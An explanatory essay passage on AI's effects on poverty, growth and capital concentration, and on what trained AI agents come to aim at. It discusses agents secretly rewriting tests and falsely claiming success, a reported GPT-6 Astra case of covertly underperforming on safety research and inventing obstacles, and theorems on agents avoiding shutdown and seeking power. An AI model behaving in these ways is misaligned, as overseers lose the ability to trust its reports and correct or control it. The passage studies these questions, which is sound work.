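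Amodei guesses that about half of the health benefits of AI could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. That would be very fast. The 62% fall in HIV deaths, one of the great successes of global health, took 23 years. But some future treatments could be much easier to deliver. A malaria vaccine that people needed only once would be simpler to distribute than drugs they must take each time they fall ill. Releasing genetically modified mosquitoes that can't spread the disease might protect whole regions without anyone visiting a clinic.

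### Early evidence from medicine and schools

AI has already helped produce drugs that have reached human trials. In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2025), Xu and colleagues tested rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. AI had helped choose the drug's target protein and design its molecule. They gave 71 patients one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, the 18 patients on the highest daily dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while the 17 on placebo lost 20. This is encouraging, but the groups were very small and the trial was designed mainly to test safety. It would take a larger and longer trial to show whether the drug extends patients' lives.

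There is stronger evidence that AI can diagnose illness. In 2025, Microsoft tested a system called MAI-DxO on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system asks questions and orders tests before it decides on a diagnosis. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that it was right in up to 85% of cases. The 21 doctors in the comparison scored about 20%, but The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* noted that they were all generalists and could not consult textbooks, search engines or colleagues.

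*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a newer study that gave the doctors a fairer test by letting them use reference materials. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time and the doctors 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The cases were still simulations, and in a real hospital a generalist would refer many of the hardest ones to a specialist. The comparison may be more relevant where there are no specialists, but patients there also need someone to carry out tests and provide treatment.

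*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics to clinicians with and without an AI tool that checked their decisions and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. But the study found no statistically significant difference in how many patients later said they were not feeling better. Fewer errors should eventually mean healthier patients, but most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so any effect on health is hard to detect.

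*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI tutoring in Nigeria. Secondary school students used a chatbot in after-school English lessons for six weeks, with teachers guiding them. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from additional teaching time.

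These systems are much less capable than the AI in Amodei's forecast, but they could still be valuable in places with few doctors or well-trained teachers. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends that poor countries start with cheap tools that work by text message or voice call on basic phones. According to the report, the internet took about 20 years to reach lower-income countries, but middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. Infrastructure is a bigger obstacle. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet access, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026).

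### Why poor countries might stop catching up

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell explains that the poorer countries had many workers with little equipment or modern know-how. A sewing machine adds a lot to the output of someone who has been sewing by hand, so importing machines and methods raised production quickly. Rich countries already had the machines and could grow only as fast as technology improved.

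In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) warn that AI could reverse the gains that developing countries have made from joining the world economy. If machines can do the work by themselves, a large supply of cheap labour no longer attracts factories. A company might still build an automated factory in a poor country, but the profits would go to its owners, who may live elsewhere.

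Suppose a rich country has $200,000 of capital per person and a poor one has $5,000. If machines do all the work and capital earns 20% a year in both places, incomes are $40,000 and $1,000 per person. If both countries reinvest half of their income, both economies grow by 10% a year and the gap remains 40 to 1. Population growth could widen it. Mahler reports that the population is growing by nearly 2.5% a year in countries where extreme poverty is above 10%, compared with 0.5% elsewhere. At those rates, the gap in income per person would reach about 64 to 1 after 24 years.

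Average income in the poor country would still have risen more than fivefold, to about $5,400 a year, or almost $15 a day. Extreme poverty could therefore end even if catch-up growth does, but only if the income reaches the people who need it. According to the World Bank's poverty report, nearly all poor households have just one productive asset, their own ability to work. These households could benefit from cheaper goods if wages hold up, as they do on average in Restrepo's model. But if wages collapse, the households might gain nothing from a rise in their country's average income.

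Natural resources offer some countries another source of income, but Trammell puts their share of world income at only about 5%. Foreigners also own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of those in South Africa.

This creates a problem for the most optimistic part of Amodei's forecast, a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year, with half of that coming from better economic decisions made with AI's help. His precedent is East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10% a year in the late twentieth century. But they did so largely by employing millions of people in export factories, a route that automation may close. Amodei mentions this difficulty for countries that have not yet industrialised, but leaves it to economists and policymakers to solve.

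His estimate is also optimistic. He writes that 20% annual growth would bring sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's current level, roughly $13,000, in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, it would reach only about $5,000 in five years and about $12,400 in ten, or about $9,700 in ten if the population grew by 2.5% a year.

For now, AI may threaten fewer jobs in poor countries than in rich ones. The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of existing jobs at risk in low- and middle-income countries and could substantially raise productivity in another 16.2%. In high-income countries, it estimates that 14.2% of jobs are at risk. These estimates are for AI that still leaves most work to people. Korinek and Stiglitz's warning becomes more serious as machines take over more of that work. Poor countries could therefore gain from AI for some years before losing their main route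 to higher incomes.

### What a small transfer could do

If wages and catch-up growth no longer raised the incomes of the poor, transfers from a much larger world economy could. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. The table shows how much each of the poorest billion people would receive per day if the world gave them a fixed share of its output, not counting their own earnings.

| Size of the world economy | 0.1% of output | 1% of output |
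|---|---|---|
| Today | $0.33 | $3.29 |
| 10 times larger | $3.29 | $33 |
| 100 times larger | $33 | $329 |

The $3 poverty line accounts for lower prices in poor countries, but the amounts in the table do not, so most recipients could buy more than the table suggests. At 30% annual growth, the world economy would become ten times larger in about nine years, compared with 78 years at 3%.

The world could already give the poorest billion people more than $3 a day each for 1% of its output (first row), but it hasn't done so. Growth would cut the share of income needed for the same help to a tenth or a hundredth of that, which might make voters and governments more willing to provide it but would not ensure that they did.

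Getting the money to people would also be hard in some places. The World Bank expects that by 2030, 87% of people in extreme poverty will live in sub-Saharan Africa, in countries affected by conflict or instability, or both. Mahler counts 43 countries that are not on course to cut extreme poverty to 10% by 2050, and in 33 of them he finds conflict, economic mismanagement or serious corruption. Payments to people's phones could bypass some weak institutions, but families in a war zone may find little to buy.

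Governments would also have to raise the money, mostly by taxing the owners of machines. Trammell thinks this would be easier in one respect, because high taxes would no longer discourage people from working. But owners could move their investments abroad much faster than they can now. He imagines an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If she earns 5% a year and puts all her new investment in the other country, she will have twice as much capital there in around a decade. At 100% a year, it takes one year. A country that tried to fund large transfers this way could therefore quickly lose much of its tax base, unless other countries agreed to tax capital too.

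## What AI agents aim at and when this leads them to seek resources

Taxes and transfers can spread the gains from automation only if people still decide what the machines' output is used for. Whether people keep that control depends partly on what AI agents aim at. Developers train a model on text, ratings and practice tasks, and its aims result from that training rather than from a final goal that developers enter directly.

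### How training gives a model aims

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. Predicting what a character will do next is easier if you can tell what she wants, so the model learns to continue the words of a nurse, a con man or a chess champion. At this stage it can imitate many characters but has no character of its own.

Developers then train the model to play one part, usually a helpful and honest assistant. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns from these comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers then train the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. Many developers also write a specification, which describes how the model should behave, and use other AI systems to grade the model's answers against it.

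To become an agent, the model also practises whole tasks, such as fixing a faulty program. Software or another model scores the result, and training makes the steps that led to a high score more likely. The score doesn't depend on why the agent took those steps. If an agent is rewarded whenever a program passes its tests, it can earn the reward by repairing the program or by secretly rewriting the tests, and training will strengthen whichever it did.

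Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo predicts in *AI Goals Forecast* (2025) that training a model to follow instructions will probably give it roughly the intended character, but that long practice on difficult tasks will then distort its aims by rewarding it for departing from that character. The forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario that he and several colleagues wrote about how AI might overtake people.

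Suppose, for example, that an agent earns 1 point for finishing a task and nothing for admitting failure, and loses 2 points if the grader catches it falsely claiming success. If the grader catches one false claim in five, a false claim earns 0.4 points on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2), so training favours it over an honest admission. Training favours honesty only if the grader catches more than a third of the false claims. The agent's concept of honesty might loosen until it no longer counts a convenient turn of phrase as dishonest, without the agent becoming an outright liar.

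Kokotajlo also describes how an instrumental goal could become final. An agent might at first gather resources because they help it be a good assistant. Repeating that reasoning every time takes computation and sometimes gets in the way, so training may gradually remove it and leave a drive to gather resources whether or not they help anyone.

### What an agent might end up wanting

The forecast is about Agent-3, an imaginary system from the scenario that can do all the work of a human research engineer. In the simplest case, Agent-3 follows its written specification. This is plausible because the graders consult the specification when they score its behaviour. But graders make mistakes, and if seeming honest scores higher than being honest, training will pull the agent away from the specification.

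Agent-3 might instead do what its developers meant, even where that differs from the specification. This could be the better outcome, because a specification, like any long legal code, would have gaps and unintended consequences. A model as capable as Agent-3 would understand what people intend, but it might not adopt those intentions. Hundreds of employees may also intend different things, and their intentions affect training much less directly than the specification does.

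Kokotajlo thinks the most likely outcome is that some distorted version of these aims plays a large part. An agent can follow some rules, such as never threatening a user, without losing anything, but stopping to ask whether each task belongs to an unethical scheme would take time and lower its score. Suppose the specification tells an agent to act in humanity's best interests, and the agent stops work to complain that humanity would be better off if its own company slowed down. The developers would probably treat this as a bug and train it away, and the agent would learn to believe that the company's work is good for humanity. However, a badly misaligned agent might not think in terms of the specification at all.

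Another possibility is that Agent-3 comes to care about reward itself. An agent that cares about anything else will sometimes score lower than one that cares only about its score, so training should push it towards caring only about its score. Kokotajlo doubts this mainly because human brains also learn from reward, yet few people apart from drug addicts organise their lives around it. Conflicts between reward and other aims may also be too rare in training to matter. Developers could look for this aim by setting traps where the agent can earn a high score by breaking an obvious rule.

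Or Agent-3 might pursue a proxy, a goal that correlated with reward in training but that nobody intended. In an experiment that Kokotajlo describes, a small neural network learned to find cheese in a maze where the cheese was always near the top right-hand corner. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went to the corner instead. Gaining knowledge and resources helps earn reward in many tasks, so these proxies might become final goals. But the intended goal also correlates with reward, and nobody can yet reliably predict which of these goals a network will learn.

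Agent-3 might also take its character from science fiction about rogue AI, or reason its way to a moral view that nobody taught it. Kokotajlo and two co-authors of the scenario, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated the probability that each kind of aim would feature prominently. Several aims could be prominent at once, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Aim | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
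|---|---|---|---|
| The written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| The developers' intentions | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, including instrumental goals turned final | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Three people who worked closely together put the chance that Agent-3 would aim for reward at 5% to 50%, so their individual figures deserve little weight. They agreed more about how aims would combine, each giving at least an 80% chance that Agent-3 would pursue different aims in different circumstances. Kokotajlo compares this to a company with a humanitarian mission that maximises profit unless that would blatantly violate the mission. Such an agent could pass every test with a clear rule and still pursue something else when the rules were unclear.

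### What current models seem to prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences in 23 existing language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and made the models choose between two at a time by answering A or B. They presented the pairs in both orders and repeated the questions to estimate how often a model preferred one outcome to the other.

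They then tested whether a single scale of value could account for all of a model's choices. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is worth 1 point more than y on average and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better the formula fits the answers, the closer the model comes to having one consistent ranking.

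Larger models had more definite preferences and fewer contradictory cycles, such as preferring a parrot to a car, a car to a holiday, and a holiday to a parrot. Tossing a coin for each choice would produce cycles in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%. Some preferences were disturbing, including cases where models valued themselves above people. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have already emerged in these models.

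That conclusion is open to several objections. The models had to choose even when they had no preference. If a model always answered A when it had no view, asking with the options in both orders would produce an even split, which the formula would treat as valuing the two outcomes nearly equally. The consistency could also come from knowledge of what people want, which a model could use to rank outcomes consistently, just as a novelist can answer consistently for a character she dislikes. The ranking might still influence what the model does, but the models only answered questions, so the results didn't show whether a model that says it would like AIs to own property would do anything to bring that about.

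In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse on programming tasks when they looked like safety research. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, the company built pairs of tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

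OpenAI had begun investigating because its researchers were having trouble. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the company describes Astra abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. The model's written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do this. IT之家 reports that a gap of 4.7 percentage points remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and runs in which Astra explicitly decided to withhold help. The gap shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI excluded every run with even a brief ethical doubt.

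This pattern looks more like excessive caution than a deliberate attempt to obstruct safety research. Some of the work involved training other models to evade monitoring, which resembles the harmful requests that models learn to refuse. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence that the model was strategically trying to obstruct the research, but couldn't rule out motives that never appeared in its written reasoning. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI researcher Neel Nanda commented that an aligned model would simply have said it didn't want to help.

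The case fits a distorted specification quite well. Astra seems to have kept a rule against helping with harmful things, but applied it too widely and become less open about doing so. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. One of the automated graders also rated hidden underperformance higher than an open refusal or full completion, although OpenAI could not establish that this was the cause.

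Neither finding is much evidence about long-run aims, because a model can rank 500 outcomes, or put less effort into a programming task it dislikes, without planning for anything beyond the current conversation.

### How far an aim reaches

An agent that wants only to finish today's report has no reason to compete for the resources of the next century. Suppose an agent could give up 1 unit of what it values today to gain 100 units in two years. If it cares 1% less about results for each day it has to wait, the future gain is worth about 0.07 units to it, so it will refuse the trade. If it cares 1% less for each year, the gain is worth 98 units, and it will accept. Two agents with the same abilities and the same kind of goal would therefore behave very differently if one cared much less about later results than the other.

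The AI researcher Richard Ngo describes goal-directed agency as a combination of six traits, each of which can be strong or weak. An agent with all of them understands that it is part of the world, considers long plans, and chooses between plans by their results. It cares about effects that are large or far away, works towards a single plan without internal conflict, and changes the plan when circumstances change. A satnav that reroutes drivers around traffic is slightly goal-directed because it responds to results, but it doesn't take account of anything after the journey. An AI system could answer scientific questions better than any person and still lack most of these traits.

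Ngo thinks that such traits have to develop during training and don't come automatically with intelligence. Training tasks are short compared with human history, so they don't directly select for agents that care about the next thousand years. Evolution didn't either, yet some people devote their lives to the distant future. An agent rewarded for collecting resources in a small simulated world might come to value resources everywhere. Developers would also have commercial reasons to build far-sighted agents, because an AI that runs a company has to consider the effects of its decisions over several years.

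In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued for an opposing picture, in which people get the benefits of superhuman AI from a large collection of services. Each service would do a limited job with limited time and computing power, and none would need a goal that lasted longer than its job. One system might propose designs for a bridge, another might test them, and a third might estimate the cost, while people choose which bridge to build. Such services could even speed up AI research.

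Using one agent for the whole bridge may be more convenient, and developers are building agents, such as Fable 5.2, that can take on longer projects. But METR's time horizons measure the length of tasks, not how far into the future an agent's goals extend. An agent could work on a bridge for a month without caring what happens after the bridge opens. Drexler's picture is therefore still possible with very capable agents, provided that people decide what each one does next.

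AI systems with only short-term goals could together form an organisation that pursues long-term ones. Christiano's automated PepsiCo, for example, could consist entirely of services that each finish a job and stop. One would set prices, another would buy trucks, and another would invest the profits in more factories. The company would accumulate resources indefinitely even though no AI system in it had goals beyond its own job. Limiting how far ahead each agent's goals extend therefore doesn't remove the need to monitor what the organisation as a whole is pursuing.

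Short reach doesn't make an agent harmless either. One that must finish a calculation by midnight might take over other people's servers at eleven.

### Why most goals make resources useful

A cancer charity and an arms dealer have very different goals, but both can use money. Bostrom argued in 2012 that some instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. The usual examples are staying in operation, acquiring resources, gathering information, and protecting one's final goals from change.

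A small decision tree shows the reasoning. An agent has finished its assigned job and can either shut down for good or keep running. If it keeps running, it can later use its servers either to study whales or to design chips. The table gives the value of each of these three outcomes to four different agents.

| What the agent cares about | Shut down | Study whales | Design chips | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
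| Whales | 0 | 1 | 0 | Keep running |
| Chips | 0 | 0 | 1 | Keep running |
| Saving electricity | 1 | 0 | 0 | Shut down |
| Only the finished job | 1 | 1 | 1 | No preference |

Suppose we know nothing about the agent's goals except that it values the three outcomes differently. There are six ways to rank them, and in four of the six, the best outcome is one the agent can reach only if it keeps running. With 99 projects to choose from instead of two, this would be true of 99% of the rankings. Keeping options open helps the agent because it can later pick whichever option suits its goal.

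Staying on to keep both projects available isn't always worthwhile. If the agent's value for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, shutting down is worth 1/2 on average and the better of the two projects is worth 2/3. Keeping both projects available is then worth up to 1/6 to the average agent. If staying on reduces the value the agent gets by 0.1, about 57% of such agents would still stay on, but if it reduces that value by 0.3, only about 38% would. The agent that cares only about its finished job would shut down if staying on reduced the value it gets at all.

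Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove general versions of the first part of this argument. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible sets of rewards and excluding the reward for its current state.

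Their theorems compare states by the options they offer. Suppose that swapping the labels on some states matches every future available from state B with one available from state A. Then, for any set of rewards, A has more power than B in at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards among the states as the reverse. If A also offers a further option that could be the best one for some set of rewards, A has more power in strictly more of the shufflings. Under somewhat stricter conditions, the theorems also show that moving towards the larger set of options is best for most shufflings.

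Turner and colleagues also consider agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time. If an agent can never leave the shutdown state, and there are several other states in which it could settle, avoiding shutdown is best under most sets of rewards. By contrast, an agent that cares only about its next step has no such reason to prefer the branch with more options later.

These proofs apply to an idealised agent that knows which state it is in and always takes the best possible action, which trained systems rarely do. They also require symmetries in the agent's world that match the options on one branch to some of those on the other. Above all, "most" here means most shufflings of the rewards, counted equally, although developers are trying to produce particular goals and avoid others. Turner and colleagues conjecture but do not prove the more alarming idea that such agents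 would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that the agent always acts optimally. Their result covers many kinds of decision-making that someone could redirect from one outcome to another by changing a setting, such as the goal. This makes the argument relevant to agents that are far from optimal, but it still concerns the range of possible settings rather than those that training is likely to produce.

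### When an agent would choose more power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) examines the same idea without assuming that rewards arrive state by state. He defines an agent as having more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries, meaning sets of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He considers an agent that maximises its expected utility and whose goals are drawn at random, without favouring any outcome over another.

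Such an agent is more likely than not to choose a position that offers every lottery it already had and some new ones. If the new position widens the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Survival usually counts as a gain in power in this sense, because an agent that is still running can do nothing and get roughly the same outcome as if it had been switched off. Free information also counts, because the agent can ignore it. Money is a less clear case, because it would have to help with every possible goal.

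Real choices usually close off some options while opening others, and in those cases the argument often yields no prediction. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict what a random agent is likely to choose. In a version of one of his examples with ten possible outcomes, the agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one outcome to 25% and leave the others at about 8% each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest should rule out the one it hates. An agent that wants only one outcome should raise its chance to 25%, because ruling out another would raise it to only 11%. Neither choice gives more power in a sense that applies to both agents.

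The argument is much stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because that would help with almost any goal. Even then, the agent has to compare trying to take control with what it would get otherwise. Suppose it rates its best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0, and a failed attempt would bring the worst. If it expects 0.9 from leaving people in charge, it should try only if its chance of success is above 90%, but if it expects 0.1, any chance above 10% is enough. So an agent that is fairly content with a world run by people is much less dangerous, even if its goals differ from theirs. Tarsney adds that in a world with many competing powers, where trying to gain control is risky and requires sacrifices, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what AI agents will do.

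One agent can gain power without others losing any. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings. Each has complete power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Conflict starts when they want different toppings and stop giving way. Similarly, an AI agent's gain in power would threaten people mainly if the agent wanted something different from what they wanted and would not defer to them.

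### From useful to dangerous

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that even if power is useful for most goals, much more is needed to show that AI agents would take it from humanity. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Concluding that AI agents are a catastrophic threat requires showing that many of them would want power so much, and care so little about the harm to people, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. He thinks neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish this.

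Thorstad's most interesting objection is that the theorems' predictions depend on how many outcomes each branch contains. If shutdown in the tree above led to a choice of eight screensavers instead of a single blank screen, eight of the ten outcomes would be on the shutdown branch, so 80% of random goals would favour shutting down. He uses a similar example, in which an agent can enter a harmless dreamland with many states and count sheep there for ever. If the theorems describe real agents, developers could make those agents safe by adding dreamlands. But if a sensible agent would see little difference between the dreamland's states, the number of states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

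He also doubts that we can judge how likely an agent is to have a bad goal by counting the possible bad goals. A man who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Picking his values at random from these options would probably make him a criminal, but that doesn't mean he only narrowly avoided becoming one, because his upbringing didn't pick them at random. An agent's training doesn't pick its values at random either.

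This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as a forecast, but it does not show that training will favour safe goals. Developers reward agents for finishing a wide variety of tasks, and money, access and information help with many of them. Training could therefore make resource-seeking more common than it would be among agents with random goals, especially if instrumental goals become final in the way Kokotajlo describes. Finding out how often this happens would require experiments on trained agents.

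Thorstad is more optimistic about what training will produce. He accepts that simple systems have learned the wrong goals. One agent, which earned rewards when no unwatered tomatoes were visible, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. But he argues that language models understand human instructions and morality far better than these simple systems do. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

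A model's account of what it would do is weak evidence of how it will act during long tasks. Astra could recognise ethical problems, but it sometimes responded to them by doing worse work without telling the user. Still, underperforming on a programming task is very far from seeking control over humanity, and Thorstad is right that no published example of a mistaken goal comes close to that.

The case for expecting dangerous resource-seeking is therefore strongest for agents that have large, lasting goals, expect little from a future that people control, and have a realistic chance of taking control themselves. A principle such as honesty or respect for the law could still restrain such an agent, if the principle survived training. But an agent can also gain resources without seeking them. If people ask it to manage a pension fund or a chain of factories, it will control capital from the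 start, and its aims will affect how that capital grows.

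## How owning and managing capital becomes long-run influence

Christiano's May 2014 essay on capital accumulation starts from a deliberately crude model. Whoever controls some of the world's resources this year also controls what those resources produce, and can reinvest it. He tracks the share of resources used to serve each value, rather than the share held by each owner. A value can be anything from a grand moral theory to one politician's self-interest. If everyone reinvested everything, these shares would never change. If some people spend part of their income instead, the share serving their values shrinks until nearly all resources serve the values of the most patient people.

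Christiano explains why this model fails as a description of history. People have always been the most important resource, and nobody can choose what the next generation will want. Someone who owns 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of its income, because most income is wages. Governments tax or confiscate large fortunes. Owners also die, and their heirs and managers want somewhat different things.

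If machines did all the work, most of these obstacles could disappear. Christiano expects owners will probably learn to choose their machines' values, so a value held by 1% of machines could pass to 1% of the next generation. With no wages to pay, the owner of 1% of the capital would receive about 1% of all income. She could also appoint a manager that shares her values exactly and never dies. Governments might still redistribute wealth, but Christiano thinks machines could gain political representation in at least some countries, in which case values common among machines would be backed by votes as well as money.

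He thought it plausible, though far from certain, that the distribution of resources would become fixed in this way. He worried most that a large share might pass to machines with alien values during the transition, before the distribution became fixed.

### How a small advantage compounds

Shares stay fixed only if everyone's wealth grows at the same rate. If one group's wealth grows at rate a and everyone else's at rate b, the ratio of their holdings after t years is

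R(t) = R(0) × e^((a − b)t)

A group with 1% of all wealth starts with a ratio of 1 to 99 between its wealth and everyone else's. It owns half of all wealth when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln(99)/(a − b) years, or about 4.6 divided by the difference in growth rates.

| Growth advantage | Years from 1% to half | Years from 10% to half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point a year | 460 | 220 |
| 2 points | 230 | 110 |
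| 5 points | 92 | 44 |
| 10 points | 46 | 22 |

Different saving habits are enough to create such an advantage. Suppose capital earns 10% a year, and one owner reinvests all of her return while everyone else spends a fifth of theirs. Her wealth grows by 10% a year and theirs by 8%, so her share of total wealth would rise from 1% to half in about 230 years. A higher return would make the same saving habits matter sooner. If automation raised the return to 50%, the gap in growth rates would be 10 points and she would need only 46 years.

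Few people are that patient. Most want to enjoy their money while they are alive, and their children may spend whatever is left. An agent whose final goal concerns the distant future has much less reason to spend early, because a dollar reinvested now buys more of what it wants later. Most agents may have no such goal, but the few that did would hold a growing share of capital. So would a patient human institution, such as a foundation set up to protect a forest for a thousand years.

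A patient saver can still lose wealth by taking the wrong risks. Suppose an investment doubles in half of all years and loses 60% in the other half. It gains 20% on average, but someone who puts everything into it every year will typically lose about 11% of her wealth a year, because one good year and one bad year leave her with 80% of what she had. If she instead invests a third of her wealth in it each year, her wealth typically grows by about 3% a year. The Kelly rule, a formula for maximising long-run growth, gives that fraction. Over a long enough time, almost all wealth would go to patient savers who invested roughly in this way.

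These calculations also assume that the advantage lasts for decades or centuries despite taxes, wars, theft and changes of mind. An agent whose goals drifted might stop saving long before it owned half of all capital.

### Why concentration used to correct itself

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that this account will probably hold in the future, though it was wrong about the past.

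In the past, capital owners who all tried to get richer lowered each other's returns. Suppose they double the number of machines while the number of workers stays the same. If each machine then earns 60% less, the owners' total income falls by a fifth, and wages rise because each worker has more equipment. If each machine earns only 10% less, the owners' total income rises by 80%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports the view that machines have not easily replaced workers in the American economy. Accumulation by the rich therefore tended to reduce capital's share of income. Once machines no longer need workers, many more of them could stay profitable, and accumulation would no longer reduce capital's share.

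Ownership of capital would start out very unequal. The wealthiest 1% of American households own 54% of the public shares that households hold, and the bottom half own 1%. Many poorer families have most of their wealth in a house, which doesn't help produce robots or chips. The fastest-growing companies are often private, so small investors can't buy into them. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

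Families that lost their money could also become unable to rebuild it. Today a spendthrift's children can get jobs and start saving again, but in a fully automated economy they would have almost no wages to save. Trammell and Patel expect wealthy people to respond by putting more money into trusts that limit what their heirs can spend. American foundations must generally spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but if capital earned 20% a year, a foundation could spend that much and still grow by about 15%. Some of the longest-lasting fortunes could therefore belong to institutions with a written purpose and no living owner.

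### Whether a capital tax would work

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a steep, progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners can't avoid it by moving their investments. To stop a patient owner's share of wealth from growing, the tax would have to offset her faster growth. If her wealth grew 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, this would take an extra annual tax of roughly 2% on her holdings. They would also tax large inheritances heavily, because people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they spend themselves. Taxing natural resources would harm growth less, but the revenue would be limited because these resources account for a small share of world income.

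They accept that a capital tax would be expensive. Suppose capital earns 20% a year and its owners reinvest everything. If the government takes 5% of the capital each year and gives it to people who spend it, growth falls to about 15%. After 20 years, the economy would be less than half as large as without the tax.

The economist Brian Albrecht thinks the tax could also hurt the people it is meant to help. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he assumes that people save only if they expect a certain return after tax. If they require 5% and the government takes half of all returns, they will invest only in machines that earn at least 10% before tax. Companies then use fewer machines, and wages fall. In his model, workers would be worse off in the long run even if they received all the revenue, because the economy would lose more than the tax raised.

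This objection is strongest during the transition, while wages still matter. Once people earn almost nothing from work, a tax can't reduce their wages much further. The objection is also weaker if the main savers are agents with very long-run goals, which might keep saving even at a low return.

Albrecht also doubts that the labour share would fall to zero. Unless machines replace people perfectly, that would require capital to keep growing faster than labour for ever, so each new machine would always have to earn more than it costs to own. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year as better models appear. If savers also want a 3% return, a machine must earn more than 33% of its value a year, however many machines already exist. If returns ever fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital receiving 70% or 80% of income.

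That would leave workers with some income, but it wouldn't stop capital from concentrating. Albrecht assumes all savers are equally patient. If some required a 5% return and others only 3%, the more patient savers would keep adding machines after the return fell below 5%, while the less patient ones would start spending their capital. The most patient savers could still end up with nearly all the capital.

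In a later addition to their essay, Trammell and Patel note that a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving. But such a tax is a poor way to limit long-run influence, because an agent that reinvests everything pays no tax until it spends. The revenue could keep people comfortable while the share of the world they control keeps shrinking.

### Whether human property would survive

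Trammell and Patel's essay discusses inequality between people. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that they assume humans will still own most of the capital. If AI agents are allowed to own property and invest better than people, he expects them to end up with all of it, even if every human property right is respected. If they aren't allowed to own property, he thinks it will be hard for them to trade and hard to keep the property system working.

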